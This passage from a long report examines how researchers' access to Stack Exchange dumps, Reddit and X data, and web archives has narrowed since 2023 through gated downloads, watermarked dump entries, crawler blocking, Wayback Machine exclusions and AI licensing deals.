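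A complete backup was supposed to offer a way around the clicking. Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process* records that a moderator who posts as Journeyman Geek suggested that someone should hold one, and that Beaudette promised to provide it on request. Journeyman Geek filed the request on 8 August 2024 and was still waiting a year later. In a post some months into the wait, Journeyman Geek wondered how "a random academic" would manage if a well-known member of the community could not. Even if the company did not plan to refuse, an unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal on a project with a deadline.

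The new process also made it harder to tell which file a study had used. The first dump under it, dated 30 June 2024, had faults, and the company released a corrected version in late August (Stack Exchange Community, 2024). Two papers that both cite "the June 2024 dump" may therefore rest on different data. Users have also reported invalid characters, missing tags and missing posts by people who had deleted their accounts (Stack Exchange's *Questions tagged [data-dump]*), though some of these faults may be unrelated to the login page. The missing posts also affected the Data Explorer, so question counts taken from it could be too low.

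### The company's reasons

Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange CC Data Now Hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) lists machine learning contests among the uses of its data that the company loved to see. By 2023, however, AI firms were building products that competed with the site, and Chandrasekar told *Wired* that platforms like his "absolutely should be compensated" so that they could reinvest in their communities (reprinted in *Reddit and Stack Overflow Ask AI Devs to Pay for Data*).

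Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* states that AI providers that take posts without giving anything back should have less and less access. The company lists gated archives, crawler blocks and rate limits as ways to steer these firms towards a paid licence, and reports that some had started posing as cloud providers to get in. It also states that academic research and efforts to preserve the collection in case the site fails should not suffer.

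Restricting the data dump is a poor way for Stack Overflow to collect money from AI firms. Charging them is reasonable, because the site has to pay for servers and staff, and firms that answer programmers' questions with its material take away visitors who used to bring in money. However, *The data dump diversion* pointed out that ChatGPT's knowledge at the time ended in September 2021, a year and a half before Stack Overflow first stopped uploading the dump, and that AI firms could still copy the web pages. Doctoral students don't have the options of large AI firms, which can crawl the site or buy a licence as Google and OpenAI have done.

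It is also hard to tell how much of the money reaches the community, because the company promises in its post to put licensing revenue into the platforms but gives no amount. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) examined how contributors reacted to four company posts connected with AI. Among the reactions that dealt with compensation, 99% were negative. This figure can't represent all contributors, because the study selected 81 influential posts by users with a reputation above 1,000, and people who reply to a company announcement are often the ones it has annoyed. But it does suggest that the promise of reinvestment persuaded few of the most engaged contributors.

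### Whether the pledge breaks the licence

CC BY-SA permits commercial reuse and forbids anyone who redistributes the material from adding restrictions. Critics think the pledge adds such a restriction. AMtwo adds that the company's own terms of service require it to offer the dump under CC BY-SA, and predicts that the company would lose in court if it tried to prevent commercial use. Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves endangered websites, also considers the new terms incompatible with the licence. According to its summary, however, the terms exclude commercial use and redistribution, which goes further than the final wording it quotes.

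The final wording gives the company a possible defence. The pledge contains no claim that training on the posts infringes copyright, and the only penalty in it is the loss of future downloads. Since the licence doesn't require the company to supply dumps, the pledge may be only a condition for using a download service, without changing the rights in the posts.

The weakness of that defence is that users must make the promise to get the file. Someone who ticks the box agrees to do less with the posts than the licence permits, though they could get an identical file from a friend without making that promise. A court would have to decide whether this restricts the licensed rights or is merely the company choosing whom to serve. *The data dump diversion* (2023) reported no known court test of how the licence applies to the company's data.

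In 2023, Beaudette wrote to the company's engineers that AI firms were reusing the dumps in ways that violated "the spirit (if not the letter)" of the licence. If the firms were keeping to the letter, the company could not stop them with the licence alone, which may explain why it wanted a separate promise. Jeff Atwood, the other founder, instead wanted Creative Commons to address AI in an updated licence.

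### Fabricated posts in the 2025 dump

By mid-August 2025, a user had found fabricated entries in the question-and-answer files for several sites, and perhaps for all. The user first suspected a bug, then concluded that the company had added them on purpose. The volunteers who copy the dumps traced the practice to the 30 June 2025 release and describe the entries as watermarks.

A watermark of this kind is a false record that nobody would produce independently. If it turns up in another dataset, or if an AI model can recite it, the owner has evidence that the material came from the dump. Mapmakers have long used invented streets for the same purpose. Giving each downloader different false records can also reveal whose copy leaked, but the volunteers' notes don't establish that Stack Exchange did this. *The data dump diversion* considered such a trap two years earlier and doubted that it would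 work, because a language model doesn't normally store its training text as separate records.

Participants in the discussion on Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Fabricated data in posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps* complained that the company had not announced the invented posts. The volunteers' release notes contain no explanation from the company either. The claim that the posts are watermarks is therefore an inference, but a strong one, because it is hard to think of another reason to put invented posts in an official archive.

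The discovery raised a more serious worry that the company had also changed real posts. One participant compared the complete files of several small and medium-sized sites and found additions but no other tampering. Another thought the fakes were so blatant that subtler changes were unlikely, but warned that a handful of altered posts would be very hard to find by sampling. For example, if someone had changed 50 of Stack Overflow's roughly 60 million posts, a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. For an even chance of finding one, a researcher would have to check about 830,000 posts.

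Researchers can check for invented posts more effectively than by random sampling. Unedited posts should match an earlier dump exactly, and researchers can look up new or edited ones on the live site. But the old dumps didn't require this work, and a mismatch doesn't always mean that a post is fake, because the site has since deleted some posts. A few invented posts would hardly change a count of all Python questions, but they could matter in a study of a small site or one that quotes individual posts as evidence of what programmers think.

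*Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (Stack Exchange Community, 2025) reports that volunteers found no watermarks in that dump when they uploaded it in January 2026. The notes on a public copy of the next release, *Stack Exchange data dump* (2026), don't mention watermarks, which is weaker evidence that it has none. *We should probably start taking backups of Stack Overflow* (Mendhak, 2026) treats the watermarks as a brief experiment. That may be right, but volunteers can only report watermarks they recognise. The notes are unclear about releases between June and December 2025, so anyone who uses one should check it against the volunteers' list of known watermarks.

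### The volunteers' copies

Volunteers now log in each quarter, download all the files and put them back on the Internet Archive. They also share them as torrents, which let people download pieces of a file from one another's computers. The December 2025 release is about 92 GB and contains 364 files, one for each site and one for its discussion pages. It leaves out the Windows Phone site, which closed years ago and survives only in older dumps.

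To help researchers trust the files, the volunteers publish a list of watermarks that describes their format so that others can filter them out. They also publish checksums, short codes that a program calculates from a file and that change if anyone alters the file. Stack Exchange posts official checksums too, but according to the volunteers it replaces them without notice when it updates a file. A researcher with the earlier version can then no longer see the old checksum and may wrongly conclude that the download was faulty.

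A torrent link contains a code calculated from the files, so changed files need a new link. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump (2025-12-31)* (2025) also supplies a citation. The unofficial copy is now the better one to cite for anyone who wants others to be able to repeat a study.

*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) explains that security researchers typically analyse a single snapshot from the Internet Archive, and that their results hold for the time of the study because programmers keep editing the code. Checking whether a result still holds requires running the same analysis on a later snapshot. Researchers therefore need a series of snapshots in the same format, and since 2024 the public part of that series has depended on volunteers.

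Individuals can use these copies with ordinary tools. Mendhak loaded Stack Overflow's questions and answers, 105 GB once unpacked, into a free database and built a small trial search for them. He advises downloading the torrents and continuing to share them, and taking one copy directly from the company while it is still available.

The arrangement is fragile because somebody with an account has to fetch each release. LunarWatcher urges others to download from the company as well, partly so that the company can't easily identify and block the uploader. Beaudette did say in July 2024 that the company would not refuse the dumps to someone because of what "a downstream user MIGHT do". By June 2026, a downstream user, raj2708 (2026), had turned the March 2026 dump into *stackexchange-all*, a dataset of instruction-response pairs, the usual format for teaching a chatbot to answer questions. raj2708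 named the Internet Archive as the source, and people downloaded the dataset 1,386 times in a month. The pledge slows access for researchers who respect it but hasn't kept the posts out of training data.

### Reddit and X

AMtwo points out that an API is useful for looking up particular posts, while a dump is better for analysing a whole collection. Researchers studying X and Reddit relied on free APIs, and for Reddit they also had Pushshift, an independent archive that collected posts and released them in monthly files. By 2019 Pushshift held 651 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments, going back to 2005. Its search API let researchers find old discussions without collecting them from Reddit again.

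X ended free access to its API in February 2023 and began charging up to $42,000 a month, or $504,000 a year, which is more than many research grants. *The data dump diversion* notes that the price rise was a response to language models but shut out researchers who had nothing to do with AI.

Reddit announced its own restrictions that spring and soon afterwards cut off Pushshift. *Restricting Reddit Data Access Threatens Online Safety & Public-Interest Research*, an open letter from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research to Reddit's chief executive, described Pushshift as a resource that journalists, online communities and thousands of academics used. From July 2023, Reddit charged heavy users $0.24 per 1,000 API calls but kept light use free. It later restored Pushshift's access, but only for approved moderators, and set up a separate programme that academics can apply to. Reddit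 has also blocked the Wayback Machine from most of its pages.

The table compares the main routes. The Reddit and X prices date from 2023, and both companies can change them at any time.

| Route | What was open | What replaced it | Who may use it | What they must accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange data dump | The whole network on the Internet Archive, until April 2024 | Quarterly files, one site at a time | Anyone with an account | A pledge not to train language models |
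| Stack Exchange Data Explorer | Public database queries | Still open in 2026 | Anyone who can write a query | The open licence |
| Volunteers' copies | Not needed before 2024 | Complete releases, with checksums and a watermark list | Anyone | The open licence |
| Reddit API | Free access | $0.24 per 1,000 calls above a free tier | Developers; academics may apply to a separate programme | Reddit's terms |
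| Pushshift | Monthly files and a search API | A tool for moderation | Moderators whom Reddit approves | Reddit's terms |
| X API | Free access | Fees of up to $42,000 a month | Paying customers | X's terms |

The Data Explorer is the main exception to the trend. Developers could still query it freely when PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) appeared in August, so outsiders can track the fall in questions without the company's help. It suits counts and small extracts, but it is a poor substitute for a fixed file because its results change.

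Stack Exchange users also have a legal advantage over Reddit and X users. Contributors released their posts under CC BY-SA, so a volunteer who has a dump may republish it even if the company objects. People who post on Reddit or X license their posts to the platform but normally not to the public, so anyone who reposts those collections in full has no comparable permission.

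## How crawler blocking changes what can be copied and archived

People who can't get a data dump can still copy public pages with a crawler. For most of the web, crawling has always been the only way to collect text in bulk, since few sites released anything like Stack Overflow's dumps. Since 2023, many site owners have begun blocking crawlers to keep their text out of AI training, and they often block web archives and university researchers as well.

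### How a site turns a crawler away

A crawler sends a name, called its user agent, with each page request. OpenAI collects training data under the name GPTBot, and Anthropic uses ClaudeBot. Before copying anything, a compliant crawler downloads the site's robots.txt file and looks for rules under its own name. If it finds none, it follows the general rules, which owners mark with an asterisk. It skips the pages disallowed by the rules that apply to it. But a crawler can ignore the file or give a false name.

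Some owners therefore add active blocking. The web server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles the site's traffic, checks each visitor's user agent or internet address and refuses to send pages to those on a blocklist. This stops even crawlers that ignore robots.txt, if the filter recognizes them. Active blocking is harder for researchers to study than robots.txt, which anyone can read, because they have to send test requests to discover a block.

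An imaginary programming forum that wants visitors from Google Search but no AI training might have this file:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site, so the first rule lets Google's search crawler in everywhere and the second keeps GPTBot and CCBot out. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, the non-profit whose public collection of web pages goes back to 2008. If the file excluded only GPTBot, OpenAI could still get the forum's posts from Common Crawl. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of Common Crawl made up over 80% of the training corpora of GPT-3 and Meta's Llama.

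Blocking CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, also limits what researchers who don't build models can study. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) drew on all 71 crawls that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. It used the crawls from before ChatGPT to measure how often its detector mistook human writing for AI text. A forum that has blocked CCBot throughout that period is missing from studies like this one.

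The last rule goes further because the asterisk covers every crawler the file hasn't named, including one a doctoral student has just written. Owners use it to save work. Robots.txt traditionally lists crawlers by name, with no way to exclude them by purpose, and the bot analytics company Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that the chore of listing AI crawlers individually had led many owners to block all crawlers.

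### The Data Provenance audit

*Consent in Crisis* was the first large measurement of these restrictions. It came from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the sources of training data. They sampled sites from three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all filtered versions of Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each corpus, about 3,950 in all after removing overlaps. They then added a random 10,000 of the 10.1 million sites that all three corpora shared. They used the Wayback Machine to collect monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

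Tokens are the words and parts of words into which a language model splits its input. The study counted a token as restricted if its site completely excluded at least one crawler belonging to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. About 1% of the tokens in the three corpora were restricted in mid-2023, and 5% to 7% were in April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

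Counting tokens makes sense because sites differ so much in size. Suppose a corpus contains one forum with 99,000 tokens and 99 blogs with 1,000 tokens each. If the forum blocks crawlers, only 1% of the sites have closed, but half the text is unavailable. If ten blogs block them instead, 10% of the sites have closed and about 5% of the text is unavailable. The real web resembles the first case. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive robots.txt files on 3.4% of the random sites but on 26.5% of the top 2,000.

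Token counts have their own weaknesses. C4 dates from April 2019, so its counts understate sites that have grown since then. A small forum with the only good discussion of an old programming language also adds almost nothing to the total, though its readers would miss it more than they would miss another large newspaper.

The audit's headline figures also overstate what the public lost, because the audit counted a token as "restricted" even if the site excluded only one company's crawlers. As of April 2024, the owners of the largest C4 sources had excluded OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of tokens, Common Crawl's from 13.3% and the Internet Archive's from 3.2%.

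Many sites' robots.txt files conflicted with their terms of service. Around 45% of C4's tokens, with a wide margin of error, came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, but robots.txt rules restricted only about 5%. Most crawlers don't take terms of service into account. Some of the conflict arose because terms can limit use to non-commercial purposes, but the usual robots.txt commands cannot. Sites with such terms often had robots.txt rules that excluded crawlers regardless of purpose, which may have shut out academics by accident. Other conflicts were mistakes. On 4.5% of sites, the owner had excluded "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic said were not its own, but not ClaudeBot.

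In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion links to captioned images. In the English-language samples they checked, 60% of the images from the 50 biggest sources came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping, the bulk copying of pages by software.

### Who blocks, and how that has changed

In August and September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites, according to data from Google's Chrome browser. For news, they used a separate list of 3,668 outlets that the organization Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy. The table gives the share of each group that completely excluded GPTBot.

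| Group of sites | Share excluding GPTBot |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 most visited | 25.2% |
| 100,000 most visited | 13.4% |
| 1 million most visited | 10.6% |
| Shopping sites | 4.0% |
| Education sites | 9.0% |
| News outlets | 34.2% |
| News outlets with high factual ratings | 55.4% |
| News outlets with low factual ratings | 3.7% |

Of the top million sites, 9.5% excluded Common Crawl's CCBot, only slightly fewer than excluded GPTBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl that developers use for training. Over 20% of its tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that now exclude CCBot. The older copies still exist, but CCBot can't collect corrections or new material from those pages.

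*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, and also used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones excluded at least one of the 63 AI user agents the study looked for, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Popularity alone didn't explain the gap.

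Archived robots.txt files show that the share of reputable news sites excluding at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, to 50% by January 2024. It then rose more slowly, to nearly 60% in May 2025. Over the whole period, the share excluding Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, went from 4.8% to 48.3%, so Common Crawl has lost permission to copy new pages from about half of the reputable news sites with a robots.txt file.

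The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is less clear for active blocking. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage under a neutral name and then as ClaudeBot, which 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. When they used the name Anthropic-AI, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused. Estimates based on robots.txt alone would therefore overstate how much misinformation a crawler could collect.

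Site owners don't always write these rules themselves. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that website-building software and search optimization tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), Cloudflare has created a robots.txt line that states separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training, and has announced that it will add the line to the files it manages for customers. Stating a purpose is an improvement on listing crawlers by name, but when the line is added by default, one company's setting can look like thousands of separate decisions by site owners.

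Some publishers now block every crawler except those on an approved list. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that Dow Jones, which owns the newspaper, switched to this system in May 2026 and approves more than 60 bots. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers do the same, including Reuters and the technology news site The Register. Approved lists are especially bad for new research projects, because their crawlers won't be on them.

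### Which crawlers ignore the file

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. Some other crawlers don't, and Deck notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, has used undeclared "stealth crawlers" to get around the files. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler disregarded robots.txt, 26 of the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues followed changed their rules from partial access to a complete ban. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes how a small newsroom in the San Francisco Bay Area turned to active blocking after finding that its robots.txt file didn't work.

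The tests found that several large AI companies follow robots.txt, so the news site heise overgeneralizes when it states in *Fighting AI training* that AI companies do not. Some apparent violations come from unrelated bots that use a well-known crawler's name. Others come from companies that run several crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when someone asks about it, so a site that excludes only GPTBot will still get visits from ChatGPT-User. If a company trains on its users' conversations, text from those pages could end up in its training data anyway.

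Robots.txt works best against organizations that identify themselves and care about their reputation, including Common Crawl and most academic projects. A company that disguises its crawler can still take the pages, while the public copy that outsiders could inspect gets smaller. Active blocking only partly corrects this. An anonymous site administrator, commenting on Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, described AI crawlers that responded to successive blocks by moving to cloud services and then to home internet connections.

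### Why site owners block

AI bots can slow a site down or take it offline, and some owners can't afford bigger servers, as Techdirt acknowledged in a June 2026 article that otherwise defends open crawling. Known Agents estimates that bots accounted for around 34% of pageviews on more than 5,000 randomly chosen sites in the autumn of 2026, and that 29% of those bots were AI-related. The company sells tools for controlling bots, so it benefits if site owners worry about them, but by its own estimate most bots aren't AI-related.

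Site owners also fear losing visitors. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study of 68,879 Google searches in which people clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% when it didn't. They clicked a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, since Google may show them mostly for questions that a short answer can settle. The researchers also had to repeat the searches later to work out who had seen a summary. Still, sites that depend on advertising have good reason to worry.

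The third complaint is unpaid use. News Corp, which owns Dow Jones, has a deal with OpenAI worth more than $250 million, and OpenAI's crawlers are on The Wall Street Journal's approved list. Dow Jones says it is using its new rules to tell other companies that they must negotiate. For a publisher of that size, robots.txt is partly a way to bargain.

The owner of a small site has less choice and may have to accept AI training to be found through search. More than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classified came from bots that serve several purposes, so a rule against training can also remove a site from search results.

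These are fair reasons to restrict AI companies, but they apply unevenly to everyone else. A badly written academic crawler can also overload a server. A web archive, however, probably takes away much less advertising income than AI summaries do, so the case against archives depends mainly on whether AI companies copy from them.

### The Wayback Machine

Reddit announced on 11 August 2025 that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine could save only its homepage, not posts, comments or user profiles. A spokesperson said the company knew of "instances where AI companies violate platform policies" and take Reddit's data from the archive (Slashdot's *Reddit Will Block the Internet Archive* (2025)). Reddit didn't name the companies. It had a commercial reason to restrict the archive, because it lets only AI companies that pay train on its data (heise's *Used by AI crawlers*).

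Reddit also gave privacy as a reason. According to *New age of internet censorship*, the spokesperson wanted the archive to delete posts that had been removed from Reddit. This objection would apply even if no AI company took data from the archive. A person who deletes an embarrassing post may well want every copy gone, but an archive that deletes whatever a platform deletes can't show what the platform removed.

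News publishers followed. In January 2026, the journalism site Nieman Lab checked 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one of four crawlers it associated with the Internet Archive. Its report, as quoted by Techdirt, puts USA Today Co.'s share of the 241 at 87%, while a later article by the same reporters puts it at about 80%. The higher figure fits the list better, because the company owned 18% of the 1,167 sites, or about 210, which is 87% of 241. One company-wide decision therefore seems to account for all but about 30 of the 241 sites.

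By May the count had reached 382, including 342 local news sites (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*). Some of the increase may come from a wider search, because the reporters had added crawler names and checked sites outside the original list. They also counted sites that excluded a crawler name the archive says it doesn't use. That error shouldn't affect the count of USA Today Co. sites, which also excluded a second crawler, archive.org_bot.

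The restrictions vary in strength. The New York Times uses active blocking as well as robots.txt. The Guardian keeps its articles out of the archive's API and page search but still allows copies of its homepages and topic pages. Its head of licensing, Robert Hahn, called the API "an obvious place" for AI companies to connect their machines but considered the Wayback Machine "less risky" (Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*). For the Des Moines Register, the Wayback Machine displays a notice that the address "has been excluded", and this exclusion apparently also hides copies made before the restriction.

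The Internet Archive replies that it built the Wayback Machine for human readers and that it already limits download speeds, filters requests and watches for new scraping patterns. Its terms of use permit only scholarship and research. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, calls the publishers' reasoning "unfounded", because the archive can control what leaves its collection and still save pages (The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*). No publisher could show Nieman Lab direct evidence that an AI company had taken its articles through the Wayback Machine.

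The publishers do have some grounds for their fear. Longpre and colleagues list the Internet Archive among the non-profits whose data AI developers have taken for training, and Reddit says it knows of specific cases. The archive's limits reduce this risk without removing it, and they can also obstruct ordinary users. In February 2026 one reader told Techdirt that the archive had locked them out after they opened two articles. This is a single anonymous complaint, but it shows how an archive under pressure to stop machines can become less useful for research even when no publisher blocks it.

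### What outsiders can no longer check

The Wayback Machine's copies of Reddit pages used to preserve deleted posts and record what particular communities discussed (Ars Technica's *Reddit blocks Internet Archive to end sneaky AI scraping*). The daily homepage copies still being made show only which posts were popular. If a moderator or the company now removes a discussion, an outsider who didn't save it has little chance of proving what it contained.

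For news, the main loss is the ability to detect silent edits. Kennedy, in *The Internet Archive faces a new threat*, used the Wayback Machine to follow how The New York Times changed its coverage of the October 2023 explosion at Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. The paper first reported that Israeli forces had bombed the hospital and later had to retreat from that claim. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s*, explains that publishers can keep their own archives, but a copy held by someone else is better evidence against them.

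The Wayback Machine has never held a complete copy of the web. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of webpages from 2013 were gone ten years later, and an Internet Archive analysis estimates that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the pages that Pew's study found missing. Allowing crawlers would not have saved most of them. But a page blocked by its publisher is different from one the archive misses by chance, because the publisher may have something to hide.

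Crawler blocking also makes its own history harder to study. Longpre et al. and Steinacker-Olsztyn et al. both took their historical robots.txt files from the Internet Archive, and the Data Provenance audit had to leave out sites that couldn't be retrieved there. If more sites disappear from the archive, later audits will have the least information about some of the most restrictive site owners.

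Most of this evidence is about news, so the 60% figure can't be assumed to hold for programming sites. Education sites, the closest group in the table, excluded GPTBot about a sixth as often as news outlets with high factual ratings did. In the audit, news, forums and social media together drove the rise in restrictions, and much technical discussion takes place on forums.

Blocking the Wayback Machine does more damage to the record of programmers' discussions on Reddit than on Stack Overflow. Researchers can check Stack Overflow edits in the site's data dumps, and the older dumps still hold posts that users or moderators have since deleted. Reddit has no equivalent public dump, and Pushshift is no longer open to researchers.

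## Licensing deals and the legal fight over who may copy

A platform that has gated its downloads and blocked crawlers can charge AI companies for access to its content through licensing deals. Stack Overflow and Reddit each signed such deals with Google and OpenAI in the first half of 2024. Platforms have also sued companies that copied their content without paying, and the outcome of those cases will affect researchers who cannot afford a deal.

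### What the AI company gets

A licensing deal can cover a platform's old posts, which are useful for training a model, and a live feed of new posts, which lets the model answer questions about recent software. It can also allow the AI company to show passages to its users and require it to name the source when it does. In its deal with OpenAI, Stack Overflow supplies posts through a paid API and gets credit and links in ChatGPT.

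Stack Overflow describes its contracts as a subscription. A customer that stops paying loses access to new posts and "must retrain models without the data". This is demanding because the only reliable way to remove the posts' influence is to train again on a corpus without them. Stack Overflow doesn't explain in its post whether the customer must also withdraw models it has already released, or how anyone would check that it had retrained.

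The condition is also odd for posts under an open licence. CC BY-SA has no expiry date, and contributors can't revoke it for someone who keeps to its terms. A company that downloaded the April 2024 dump can therefore use those posts indefinitely if it credits the authors and meets the licence's other conditions, while a paying customer agrees to give them up one day. The customer must be paying for something else, and Stack Overflow advertises filtered data in a convenient structure, association with a trusted brand, and "reduced legal risk". The reduced risk may matter most, since it is unclear how a model trained on millions of posts could credit all their authors.

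Some of Reddit's licensing terms are public because they came up in court. Its contract with Google requires Google "not to enable third parties to extract and independently commercialize the licensed content", according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Another term requires partners to delete posts that users have removed, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026).

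| Term | Stack Overflow's contracts | Reddit's contract with Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Secret | Reportedly about $60 million a year |
| Resale by the AI company | Secret | Google may not let others extract and sell the content |
| Posts that users delete | Secret | Partners must delete them too |
| After the contract ends | The customer must retrain without the data | Secret |
| Full text | Secret | Secret |

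Licensing contracts can stay private even when a lawsuit relies on them. Google based part of its case against SerpApi, a company that copies search results, on three licence agreements. Rijo (2026) reports in *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* that Google filed none of the agreements with the court and named only one of the three partners. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find out which text an AI company has licensed, or even who supplied it.

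### The money, and who gets it

Reddit said in the prospectus for its 2024 stock market listing that the data licensing contracts it had signed that January were worth $203 million in total, over two to three years. In its accounts for 2024, "other revenue", which is mostly data licensing, came to about $115 million out of $1.3 billion. Nearly all the rest came from advertising, which depends on visitors, and licensing could not have replaced that income that year.

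Deals are easier to justify for a site like Stack Overflow, which has running costs to cover while it loses visitors. A subscription also gives AI companies some interest in the site's survival, because it is hardly worth renewing if there are no new posts.

Contributors object that they wrote the posts and get none of the money. SerpApi, which has an obvious interest in this argument, has used it against Reddit. In a statement carried by The Salem News, its chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, wrote of Reddit's posts that "the people who wrote it own it".

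Dividing the licensing money among contributors would give most of them very little. The Pushshift archive held about 6.25 billion Reddit posts and comments by 2019. If $60 million a year were split equally among them, each would earn just under one cent, and someone who had written a thousand would get less than $10 a year. The share would be smaller today because people have kept posting. Contributors have more to gain from a say in how the platform spends the money, or from a promise that the public can still download what they wrote.

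Restricting free access does the most harm to people who were never going to buy a licence, such as university researchers. It also makes the paid product more valuable, which gives the platform a reason to keep free downloads inconvenient.

Wikimedia, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, charges AI companies without that conflict. Its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, offers heavy users faster feeds, technical support and reliability guarantees. The free dumps and public API remain open to everyone, including companies that could afford to pay, so customers such as Google and Microsoft are paying for convenience rather than permission. Wikimedia relies mainly on donations, though, and a company whose investors expect a return may find this model harder to adopt.

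### The protest of May 2024

After Stack Overflow announced its deal with OpenAI on 6 May 2024, some contributors deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages. Moderators restored the text and suspended several of them. One game developer who had overwritten his highest-rated answers reported that moderators reversed the changes within an hour and suspended him for seven days.

The moderators had a reasonable case. Other people had edited those answers, voted on them and linked to them, and a protest message doesn't help a programmer fix a broken program. The site had long treated removing useful posts as vandalism, whatever the reason. But the suspensions also showed contributors how little control they had. They had agreed to an open licence believing that it kept their work available to everyone, and it now prevented them from withdrawing that work from a company they had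 not chosen.

Deleting the posts would hardly have hurt OpenAI, because the April 2024 data dump had already preserved the originals. Ordinary readers were the most likely to miss a deleted answer.

It is hard to tell whether the deals themselves drove contributors away, because questions on Stack Overflow had been falling quickly before either deal and AI models were improving throughout. No study seems to separate the effect of the deals from the effect of the models. A good study would need to compare Stack Overflow with a similar site that lost questions to AI at the same rate but never sold its data. The other Stack Exchange sites can't be used for this comparison because the same company owns them.

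### A trade without money

Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, propose that AI companies send forums questions that their models handle badly, instead of paying for data. The forums would publish some of these questions, their experts would answer, and the companies would learn from the public answers.

Fono and colleagues deliberately leave out payments. They argue that volunteers write for reputation and a sense of belonging, and may stop if they feel that others are selling their work. They also worry that a forum that depends on an AI company's money may start to make decisions that suit the company. Both concerns are consistent with the 2024 protest, but the evidence they cite comes from general research on incentives and on charities with corporate partners, rather than from forums that have signed deals.

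The model is a game between an AI company and a forum, played over a series of rounds. In each round, the company picks up to 100 questions from a large pool to send to the forum, and keeps the rest private because they would reveal its AI model's weaknesses. The forum then publishes up to 50 of the questions it receives. Each side's gain depends on which questions are published, and neither side knows exactly how much the other values any question.

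Fono and colleagues simulated 52 weekly rounds using 396,408 real questions posted on five Stack Exchange sites between July 2024 and July 2025. They measured the company's gain by perplexity, a score for how badly a language model predicts a piece of text, assuming that a model learns most from text it predicts badly. They measured the forum's gain by each question's view count. The two measures were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.064, so a question valuable to the company was no more likely than any other to be valuable to the forum.

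For comparison, they imagined both sides sharing everything they know and choosing the questions *S* that maximize the product of their total gains, *U*<sub>AI</sub>(*S*) × *U*<sub>forum</sub>(*S*). Multiplying favours balanced outcomes, since gains of 3 and 3 give 9 but gains of 4 and 1 give only 4. Finding the best set exactly is too hard for a computer at this scale, so they tried several shortcuts and, for each side, used the best result from any of them.

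They then tested three ways for the company to choose its 100 questions without that shared knowledge. It could pick at random, send the questions with the highest perplexity, or multiply each question's perplexity by the estimated chance that the forum would accept it and send those with the highest scores. Under the last rule, a question with a perplexity of 100 and a 10% chance scores 10, so it ranks below one with a perplexity of 40 and a 60% chance, which scores 24. The table gives the range across three language models.

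| How the company chooses | Company's gain, as a share of the yardstick | Forum's gain, as a share of the yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 14–16% | 37% |
| Highest perplexity | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Perplexity × chance of acceptance | 51–63% | 59–70% |

If a company sends a forum only the questions its model finds hardest, the forum is worse off than if the company sent random ones. The company is also worse off, because the forum rejects more of its questions. Both do better when the company considers the forum's preferences, which it can learn by watching which questions get published.

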